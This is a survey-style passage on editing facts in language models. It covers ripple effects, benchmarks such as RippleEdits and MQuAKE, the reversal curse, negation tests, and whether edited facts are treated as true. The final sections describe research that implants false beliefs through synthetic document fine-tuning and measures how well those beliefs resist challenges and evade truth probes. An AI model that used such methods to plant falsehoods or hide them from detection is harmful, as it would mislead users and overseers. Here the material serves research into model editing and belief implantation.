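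A single edit could also damage facts that no benchmark checks. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to predict which ones. (They use "ripple effects" for unwanted damage of any kind, not for logical consequences.) They took 30,319 facts about 10,571 entities from a knowledge graph, a network of entities linked by facts. Then they measured how edits to GPT-2 XL changed its perplexity on each fact. Perplexity is a score that rises as a model finds a text less likely.

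A single ROME edit did more damage to facts that the model represents similarly to the edited fact than to facts it represents differently. The researchers tested this with a second graph, which links two facts if the model represents them by similar vectors. Perplexity rose by 1.05 for the facts closest to the edit in this graph and fell by 0.96 for those with no connection to it. In the ordinary knowledge graph, where facts about Seattle are close to an edit to the Space Needle, perplexity fell by 2.20 for the closest facts and rose by 4.69 for unconnected ones.

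This agrees with ROME's formula, in which side effects depend on how much the keys overlap, not on what the facts mean. But the differences are small, and for single MEMIT edits, distance in the similarity graph had almost no effect. The experiment also covers only one model.

Wang and colleagues report that a single edit changes only a few facts significantly, but their definition nearly guarantees this. They count a change as significant if it is more than two standard deviations above the average change. Since the changes roughly follow a normal distribution, about 2% of facts will meet this threshold however large or small the damage is.

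Their examples of generated text are more informative. After an edit, the model gave wrong or nonsensical answers for some of the ten facts most similar to the edited one. The researchers repaired the damage by re-editing the five most similar facts, except for one damaged fact that was not among those five.

The effect of one edit on how well a model predicts ordinary text depends heavily on the model. Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 for GPT-2 XL, but only from 9.46 to 9.59 for Llama 3.2 3B. In extreme cases, one edit raised perplexity above a million, a collapse that usually takes many edits.

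### What the usual scores miss

Most of these results measure whether a right answer scored higher than one particular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues, in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that such scores can't show how much of a model's behaviour an edit has preserved.

They first put 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used another language model to judge whether its answers agreed with the benchmark's. Only about 33% did. For the rest, the benchmark tested whether an edit had preserved knowledge the model didn't have. They did the same with CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, then applied the standard scores to each group.

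| Questions | Share of questions (%) | Exact match (%) | Lenient score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees with benchmark | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 |

Exact match is too strict because it marks "MIT" wrong when the benchmark's answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On zsRE, the model failed this test 99.5% of the time even for facts it had learned. The score is already near zero before an edit, so it can't fall enough to show damage to unrelated answers.

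The lenient scores have the opposite fault. The zsRE score counts correct tokens under teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. Given "Massachusetts", a model can predict "Institute of Technology" without having learned anything about the person in the question. This is why the score is nearly the same whether or not the model has learned the answer.

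CounterFact's lenient score is the usual comparison between two answers, in which the model passes if it gives the reference answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer. The model passed 81.2% of the time on questions where its own answer disagreed with the benchmark's. An edit could therefore change what the model writes and still pass.

Liu and colleagues propose to drop the reference answers and compare the edited model with its former self. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token, $P$ before the edit and $P^*$ after it. The other is the overlap between their $k$ likeliest tokens, $S_k$ and $S_k^*$:

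$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}, \qquad \text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. The overlap is easier to interpret because, with $k=1$, it is the share of questions for which the model's top-ranked token is the same as before the edit.

To see how much difference this makes, they used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into the same Llama model in one batch. On CounterFact, the lenient score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's first choice of token changed for 23% of the questions. On zsRE, the lenient score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, although the first choice changed for 56%. The edits may have taught the model to answer in the benchmark's style.

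These figures are for 2,000 edits, so we can't tell from them how much damage one edit does. But they show that a steady specificity score is weak evidence that an edit has left other answers unchanged.

The new measures also have a weakness, because they count every change as damage. If an edited model begins its reply with "The" instead of "It", the overlap falls even if the answer means the same. Liu and colleagues also look only at the first token of the reply. Still, a company that has already tested a model needs to know whether it behaves as it did before the edit, and the overlap is a better measure of that than a comparison with a benchmark's answers.

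### Where a single edit leaks

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already applied the divergence measure to single edits. With neighbourhood prompts on their own, a ROME edit changed GPT-J's predictions about as much as limited fine-tuning did, and a MEMIT edit changed them about a quarter as much. Adding a sentence stating the edited fact before the prompt increased the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for limited fine-tuning.

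This measure avoids the faults of comparing two answers, and it leads to the same conclusion. A single edit mostly leaves unrelated answers alone if the text doesn't mention the edited subject. When the text does mention it, the new answer often replaces correct answers to other questions, most often when those questions are about the subject itself.

Someone who has edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris should therefore ask it how tall the tower is and who designed it, then ask about other buildings in the same conversation. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts include neither kind of test.

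## Do facts that follow from the edited one change with it?

When the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence changed too, but his birthplace did not. An edit to a language model might specify only his new team. If the model still places him in the French league afterwards, that answer contradicts the corrected one.

### Facts one or two steps away

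Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) use the Messi example to introduce RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They give its size as 5,000 edits, though its three parts add up to 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are recent changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 2,000 are false facts, half about randomly chosen subjects and half about subjects with widely read Wikipedia pages. The researchers wrote logical rules by hand for 54 relations and used them to generate an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

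The questions fall under six criteria, four for facts that should change and two for facts that should stay the same. The examples below are for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for LLaMA 7B and edits to popular subjects.

| Criterion | Example | ROME (%) | New fact in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
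| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | 20.6 | 78.0 |

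The last column is for a method that does not change the weights. Instead, the prompt begins with "Imagine that", states the new fact and then asks the question.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so failed edits and missing knowledge don't explain ROME's low scores. This filtering also means the two columns cover somewhat different questions, but their scores differ too much for that to matter much.

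They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Averaged over all six criteria and the three parts of the benchmark, ROME scored 53% on LLaMA and 63% on GPT-NeoX, while stating the fact in the prompt scored 82% and 75%. These averages make ROME look better than it is because they include a test that uses another name for the subject, which ROME nearly always passes. On LLaMA, its preservation score was also close to 100% for recent changes and popular subjects, though only 17.8% for randomly chosen ones.

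Edits to well-known subjects were less likely to carry over to the facts that follow from them. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

Of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits, only 20.5% were the old answer. In 45% of cases the model avoided answering, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. So most of these edits damaged the related fact instead of updating it.

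Stating the fact in the prompt also has limits. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects, well below LLaMA. In a sample of 100 responses to such questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49 times and LLaMA 28 times.

### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of facts. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. One edit changes WALL-E's creator to James Watt, and another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The correct answer is then Beijing.

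The main part of the benchmark has 9,218 such chains of two to four facts, with one to four false edits each. Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 of them in their experiments. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered at least one correctly.

The first column below shows how often GPT-J could answer every question when asked about each fact in the chain separately. For the last column, the model was prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. The unedited model's scores are for the original answers.

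| Editor | Every single fact right (%) | Whole question right (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Even without an edit, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of these questions correctly, despite recalling every fact. If it could combine edited facts as well as the original ones, it should have scored about 37% after MEMIT edits (91.3% of 40.5%), but it scored 7.0%. Vicuna-7B, a chat model, fell from 30.2% to 6.9% with ROME and 4.9% with MEMIT.

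Another part of the benchmark uses 1,868 questions about real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as Rishi Sunak becoming British prime minister. A model with that edit should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. After ROME and MEMIT edits, GPT-J recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 0.3% of the whole questions correctly, compared with 34.3% before editing. With MEND, it answered 16.0% correctly, and 38.2% when it wrote out its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is especially good at editing relations such as "head of state".

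GPT-J can use new facts supplied as text. Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a list outside the model. It prompts the model to split the question into smaller ones, answer each in turn, and check each answer against the most relevant entry in the list. When the list held only the false edits for one question at a time, GPT-J answered 38.9% of questions correctly with MeLLo, close to its score before any edits.

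### The same fact in reverse

ROME's designers warned that their method doesn't carry an edit over to even a consequence as simple as the same fact stated in reverse. If an edit makes Paris the capital of England, for example, it doesn't also make the capital of England Paris. In their account, GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

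Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, BAKE, makes edits such as moving Paris from France to England, then asks "What is the capital of England?" It also asks whether the capital of England is Paris. The researchers left out any edit for which the model already gave the new answer in reverse, so every model started from zero. These are results for Llama-3-8B:

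| Editor | Edited question (%) | Reverse question (%) | Reverse, yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt without changing any weights. It is the only one of the nine editors in the study that often got the reverse question right.

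The yes-or-no scores look better for weight edits, but the right answer is always "yes", so an edit that made the model more inclined to agree with any statement would raise the score. The probabilities for the open question are clearer evidence. After most of the weight edits, the new answer to the reverse question was no more probable than before, and the old answer's probability barely changed.

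Models that learn "A is B" through ordinary fine-tuning also tend to fail on "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. It occurs too in diffusion language models, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text and so don't depend on left-to-right order in the same way. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* deals with it by building keys from both ends of the statement and installing both, which again means inserting the reverse fact separately.

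### Why the consequences are missing

ROME searches for a value that makes the model give one new answer, then inserts that value for one key. Neither step computes what else follows from the new fact, so a related answer can change correctly only if the model derives it from the edited fact when someone asks the question.

The edit to Prince shows why this is difficult. A question about Carminowe's siblings produces a key for Carminowe, but the edit applies to Prince's key. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince either. To use the edit, the model would have to identify Prince as the founder and form something like Prince's key before reaching the edited layer. A question about the professions of Prince's siblings does produce Prince's key, but ROME set the value to make the model name Carminowe, and that value may not help it recall Carminowe's profession.

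This may also be why written reasoning helped ROME in MQuAKE. Once the model has written "Prince", the name is in the text and can trigger the edit. But the edited model still scored half as high as the unedited one, so the missing name can't be the only problem.

Edits can spread correctly in a model that derives some facts from others. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (206 million parameters) on the relations within 1,000 invented families. For half the families, the training text left out who the mothers and fathers were. Some of the models inferred the missing parents from the other relations with over 98% accuracy, but others could not.

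Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one MLP layer to give a woman in the data a new husband. Nearly all such edits worked in both kinds of model. The new husband usually also gained a wife and children in the models that could infer missing parents, but almost never did in the others.

The researchers explain the difference by how the models represent relations. In the successful models, a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$ could score whether a subject vector $s$ and an object vector $o$ belong together:

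$$f_r(s,o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$$

The right-hand side is the same score with the order reversed. If $M_r$ represents "husband", its transpose $M_r^{\top}$ represents "wife", so the model doesn't have to store the two separately. Multiplying two matrices combines their relations. For example, multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gives one for "father", since the husband of someone's mother is their father. The better such matrices fitted a model's hidden states, the further its edits spread to facts that follow from the edited one ($R^2 = 0.939$).

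This shows that editing one fact in a transformer can also change the facts that follow from it, at least in a tidy world with eight relations. Kim and colleagues don't know whether large models trained on ordinary text have the structure that makes this possible. The reversal results suggest that these models lack it for most facts.

In ordinary models, edits spread according to which facts depend on similar weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of two facts, $x$ and $y$:

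$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\nabla_\theta$ denotes its gradient with respect to the model's weights $\theta$. If two gradients point in similar directions, a small weight change that makes one answer more likely will usually make the other more likely too.

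Qin and colleagues tested this with ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, using questions from RippleEdits. Changes spread better when the gradients were more similar, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Some relationship of this kind follows mathematically for a tiny step of fine-tuning. The experiments found that it also holds for ROME and MEMIT, which make larger changes and compute them differently. The size of the correlation needs some caution because the results fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. They also say they haven't shown that similar gradients cause an edit to spread.

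Their examples show that this kind of spreading has little to do with logic. After an edit that made the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation have very similar gradients, so the edit made the same answer more likely for both. An edited model may also answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for that answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic", the answer the researchers wanted.

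### Working out the consequences outside the model

If an edit doesn't also change the facts that follow from it, a separate program can derive those facts and insert them. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Wikidata for patterns that often hold between relations. For example, a person's mother is often their father's spouse. They asked a language model which patterns were generally true and kept around 180 rules.

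Suppose an edit gives Alice a new father. ChainEdit finds the rule that a father's spouse is the child's mother, then queries the model for the new father's spouse. If the output is "Mary", ChainEdit inserts both the new father and Mary as Alice's mother.

With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised logical generalization on the popular part of RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. But the share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly with several new facts about one subject. With MEMIT-Merge, which finds one value for all of a subject's new facts, 98.2% of the original edits worked, and logical generalization rose from 19.3% to 61.5%.

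Dong and colleagues also tested whether missing knowledge caused the low scores without ChainEdit. They kept only questions for which the model could supply the other facts it needed. On these, MEMIT-Merge scored 19.5% alone and 71.0% with ChainEdit. Putting the other facts in the prompt raised the score without ChainEdit only to 33.1%. So the model usually had the facts it needed but didn't apply the rule.

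ChainEdit uses a procedure outside the model to work out what follows from an edit, then stores the conclusions in the weights. The model supplies facts along the way, but the rules determine which questions it is given. The method helps only with consequences that some rule covers. With MEMIT, scores for questions that combine the edited fact with another one rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as they add rules.

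*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does even more of the work outside the model. It takes the part of a knowledge graph around the edited fact and adds related facts that the model can recall. A language model then writes rules for updating this graph, such as changing a person's nationality when their birthplace changes. A planner trained on a larger model's output splits each question into steps, and the system looks up each step in the updated graph. The system also gives the question to a language model with the edited fact in its prompt, and a checker chooses between the two answers if they differ.

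| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MQuAKE, false edits (%) | MQuAKE, real changes (%) | RippleEdits, popular subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.1 | 45.3 | 8.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.4 | 43.6 | 8.2 |
| EchoEdit | 68.6 | 89.4 | 53.1 |

Without the graph, EchoEdit's score on the false edits fell from 68.6% to 32.8%, a larger drop than without the rules or the planner. EchoEdit's results are good, but they come from reasoning over an outside record of the new facts, so they are little evidence of whether changing a model's weights can achieve the same thing. AlphaEdit's scores on these questions are more relevant, and its protection of existing keys made almost no difference to them.

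### What should follow from an edit?

All these tests assume that somebody knows what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that an edit often doesn't determine this. If an editor inserts the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both could be Canadian, or both could come from somewhere else. Philosophers call this problem belief revision and have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a general way to choose.

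Ordinary edits can be just as unclear. An instruction to put the Space Needle in London comes with no source or explanation, so the edit is the same whether the tower was moved there or had always been there. It should appear in old photographs of Seattle only if it was moved.

Some of the rules in the previous experiments have this problem too. In Kim and colleagues' invented families, a woman's new husband becomes the father of her children, which is often false after a real remarriage. ChainEdit's rule that a new father's spouse is the mother can fail in the same way. Dong and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an edit makes two people siblings. Either could take the other's father, depending on who adopted whom. Their rules can express both possibilities, but someone still has to choose between them.

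Hase and colleagues also doubt that a model has any process that would revise related facts after an edit. Training teaches a model to predict the next token of a fixed body of text. It doesn't require the model to revise other facts to fit a new one, so a few more steps of similar training may not make it do so. They add that if a language model is more like a database than a person with beliefs, keeping it consistent is its developers' job.

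These arguments make some benchmark scores less reliable, since an edited model may be marked wrong for not drawing a doubtful conclusion. But they don't apply to the reversal results. If Paris is the capital of England, the answer to "What is the capital of England?" is clearly Paris, yet Llama-3-8B almost never gave that answer after a weight edit.

Hase and colleagues ran an experiment in which the right consequences were known exactly. They built a text of 204 million tokens about an imaginary world, using names and relations from Wikidata. In this world, where someone studied affects what job they are likely to have. A statistical model of the same text calculated how probable each job should be after an edit to someone's education:

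$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; P(\text{school})$$

An edit changes the probabilities of the schools, and the formula turns these into new probabilities for the jobs. In one case, editing a person's university should have changed their most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician.

The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on this text and edited it by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP matrices. The model gave the new answer to every edited question, but when the edit should also have changed a second answer, such as the job, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. The model is tiny and the editor wasn't ROME, so the figure may not carry over to larger models. Unclear consequences can't explain the low figure, though, because the formula determines what each edit should change.

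In source code, the program itself settles them. Suppose the railway calculates its family ticket like this:

`family_fare = 2 * adult_fare + child_fare(age_1) + child_fare(age_2)`

When someone edits a language model's weights to correct a fact, most facts that follow from it stay wrong until someone corrects them separately. They behave like the price of a family ticket that was typed into a table as a fixed number, which doesn't change when the child fare does. If a program calculates the price instead, correcting the function `child_fare` also corrects the family ticket price and every other price calculated with that function. The programmer doesn't have to list these prices or decide how each should change, because the code already defines how they depend on the child fare.

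## Does an edited model treat the new fact as true?

A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris" might still label the sentence "The Space Needle is in Paris" false, or switch back to Seattle as soon as a user objects. By contrast, once a railway changes its code to charge twelve-year-olds full fare, the ticket machine charges that fare even if a passenger objects.

Efficacy and generalization tests can't detect this problem, because the correct response in them is always the new answer. To detect it, researchers need questions for which "Paris" is wrong, or for which the correct response is a different word, such as "true".

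### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of question. They tested nine locate-and-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then gave the edited model the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often it still continued with "English". They also told the model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer "True" or "False" to the statement that her mother tongue is English.

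These results are for AlphaEdit on the Llama model. In the first two columns, an answer counts only if it matches the new one exactly.

| Dataset | New answer to the edited prompt (%) | New answer after "not" (%) | New fact called true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |

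Liu and colleagues conclude that an edit links the subject to the new answer and largely bypasses the words between them. The way these editors work makes that plausible. The key for "Danielle Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The editor searches for a value that makes "English" more likely after the edit prompt, and the search includes no prompts after which "English" would be wrong. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which slight, meaningless noise added to a picture of a panda makes the classifier output "gibbon".

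In the reverse experiment, the edit inserted "is not English" and the test used "is". In 83.0% of CounterFact cases, the Llama model edited with AlphaEdit gave the answer that the edit had negated.

Some of this may have little to do with editing. Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models complete the negated prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 73.1% comes from the edit. If the unedited Llama model usually continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", it was already ignoring the "not", and after the edit it treats the new fact as it treated the old one. The unedited model may also sometimes write "English", which would be correct before the edit.

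The 4.2% on Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false facts, looks like an exception. Liu and colleagues don't explain it, and they describe the negation scores on this set as usually higher than elsewhere, contrary to their own figures. The model seems mostly to have written neither the new answer nor the old one after "not", but this probably doesn't mean that it understood the negation. By the lenient rule, the new answer was still more likely than the old one in 78.2% of cases, when it should be less likely after "not" if the new fact is true.

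The true-or-false results are better evidence because the researchers checked the models' answers to these statements before editing. They left out statements that a model labeled true both before and after editing, so every success is a statement whose label changed from false to true. On Llama, AlphaEdit had the highest CounterFact score of the nine editors, 76.5%. On Qwen, it scored only 31.2%, although the model completed 86.0% of the edited prompts with the new answer.

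Some of these failures may come from accumulated damage, since each model had received 2,000 edits. The instruction to be strict might also make a model reject true statements, and the researchers don't report how often an unedited model rejects facts it knows. But neither seems likely to explain the whole gap on Qwen.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the conflict between precise editing and full understanding of a fact is built into the approach. By their own account, current editing methods get no guidance about when to withhold the new answer. Their experiments don't settle whether the conflict is unavoidable, because they don't test whether such guidance would help.

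### When the old answer comes back

A model that treated the new fact as true would also keep to it when the prompt mentioned the old one. Park and colleagues had already found that MEMIT edits often fail after a sentence that names the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested for such failures and called the edits that fail this way superficial. They put one of three texts before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that contains the old fact. For an edit that changes the U.S. president to Donald Trump, the question is "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

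The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer to CounterFact prompts.

| Editor | After a Wikipedia summary (%) | After repetition (%) | After a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept a test case only if the old answer had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these are not general failure rates. This selection makes AlphaEdit's result more striking, because AlphaEdit was not used to choose the cases but still did worse than ROME after the first two kinds of text. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two editors were about level after a Wikipedia summary, at 53.6% and 56.0%.

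To find out how the old answer returns, the researchers copied hidden states from a run with the added text into a run without it. Copying those at the subject's last token in the early layers made the new answer less likely. Copying those at the end of the prompt in the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. Some attention heads in those later layers were adding the old answer to the hidden states. Setting these heads' outputs to zero after ROME edits lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%.

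Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads hold the original knowledge. However, all three added texts contain the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. Park and colleagues' test with a sentence about FIBA is better evidence that the old fact is still in the weights, because that sentence didn't contain the old answer.

### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a broader standard, which they call belief depth. It is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. The word "belief" is shorthand here for things that researchers can measure, so the standard doesn't depend on whether a language model can believe anything in the ordinary sense. It has three parts, illustrated here with the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F:

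- *Generality.* The model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.
- *Robustness.* The model keeps to the fact when someone tells it to doubt its training, asks it to find the error in a text, or argues with it over four turns.
- *Internal representation.* The model's hidden states for the false claim resemble its hidden states for true statements.

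Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were events dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and others were events dated before the training data ended. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were blatantly false claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

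Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. This partly addresses Hase and colleagues' objection that an edit often leaves its consequences undefined. The description can specify, for example, whether a year is still the same length under the new law of gravity.

The researchers compared three ways to implant a fact. For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and the target model trains on them. They used 40,000 documents per fact (about 20 million tokens), which cost roughly $80, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. The training used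 LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original matrices fixed and learns a small change to add to them.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three measures. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. For example, one of the false facts was that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the model trained on documents and the prompted model both recommended it and cited the invented research. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave arguments for both sides and never mentioned the finding.

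Prompting and document training both did well on generality, but only document training was robust. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its recent training had included something false and to answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that it had failed.

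In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs that document training had implanted. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs also carried over fully from English documents to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state $h$ whether a statement is true:

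$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h + b)}}$$

They fitted $w$ and $b$ on 200 statements of general knowledge, then applied the probe to statements about each implanted fact. A fact passed if the probe classified the false version as true and the original as false. Facts implanted by prompting or by document training usually passed, except the blatantly false ones. But the prompted model stopped asserting the implanted facts when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence that a model treats a fact as true.

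The researchers used a stricter probe to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained the probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. It caught most of the false facts. Those it missed had all been implanted by document training, and they included every event dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

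If the probe can detect a fact, that doesn't mean the model disbelieves it. The probe may have picked up a quirk of the generated documents, which use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do.

### Where document training falls short

Document training was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave a false claim predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it ($r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures). This weakness matters less for correcting a model's errors, since most corrections are true and many are unsurprising, but it matters more if the model learned the error from a great deal of text.

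Outside evidence can also override the training. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the model often went back to them. But a search result supporting the false version swayed the original model about as much, so these reversals may have more to do with how readily models trust search results than with how well the facts were implanted.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Surprisingly, this weakened only the blatantly false beliefs. Training on chats in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true did prevent all of the beliefs.

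As a side effect, the method also makes models bring up the new fact when nobody has asked about it. In one example, a model trained on documents about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages in with the training documents and starting each document with a tag reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

Document training may not always change how a model behaves. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training shifted the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in other tasks. These are contested social issues, and a changed attitude may be harder to carry over than a changed fact such as a baking temperature.

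### Is the comparison fair to weight editing?

AlphaEdit is built for facts with a short subject and a short object, but the facts in this experiment were several paragraphs long. Slocum and colleagues therefore split each description into one-sentence claims and had a Claude model rewrite them in the required form. They could not find a good length for these sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but putting the state, year and topic in front of it muddles the key. The edits probably also included several about the same subject, which such editors handle worst.

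The inputs were unequal as well. AlphaEdit received a list of sentences, while the other method received 20 million tokens of varied text. The researchers tried giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim, but it did no better. They also tested no other weight editor, though AlphaEdit wasn't a weak choice, given its results in the true-or-false test on Llama.

The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether today's weight editors can implant a complicated claim, but not of how deeply they implant a simple one. For simple facts, the best evidence is the true-or-false test, which uses the one-sentence facts these editors are designed for. Its results depended heavily on the model. None of these studies applied document training to the same CounterFact facts, which would be the obvious way to compare it with weight editing.

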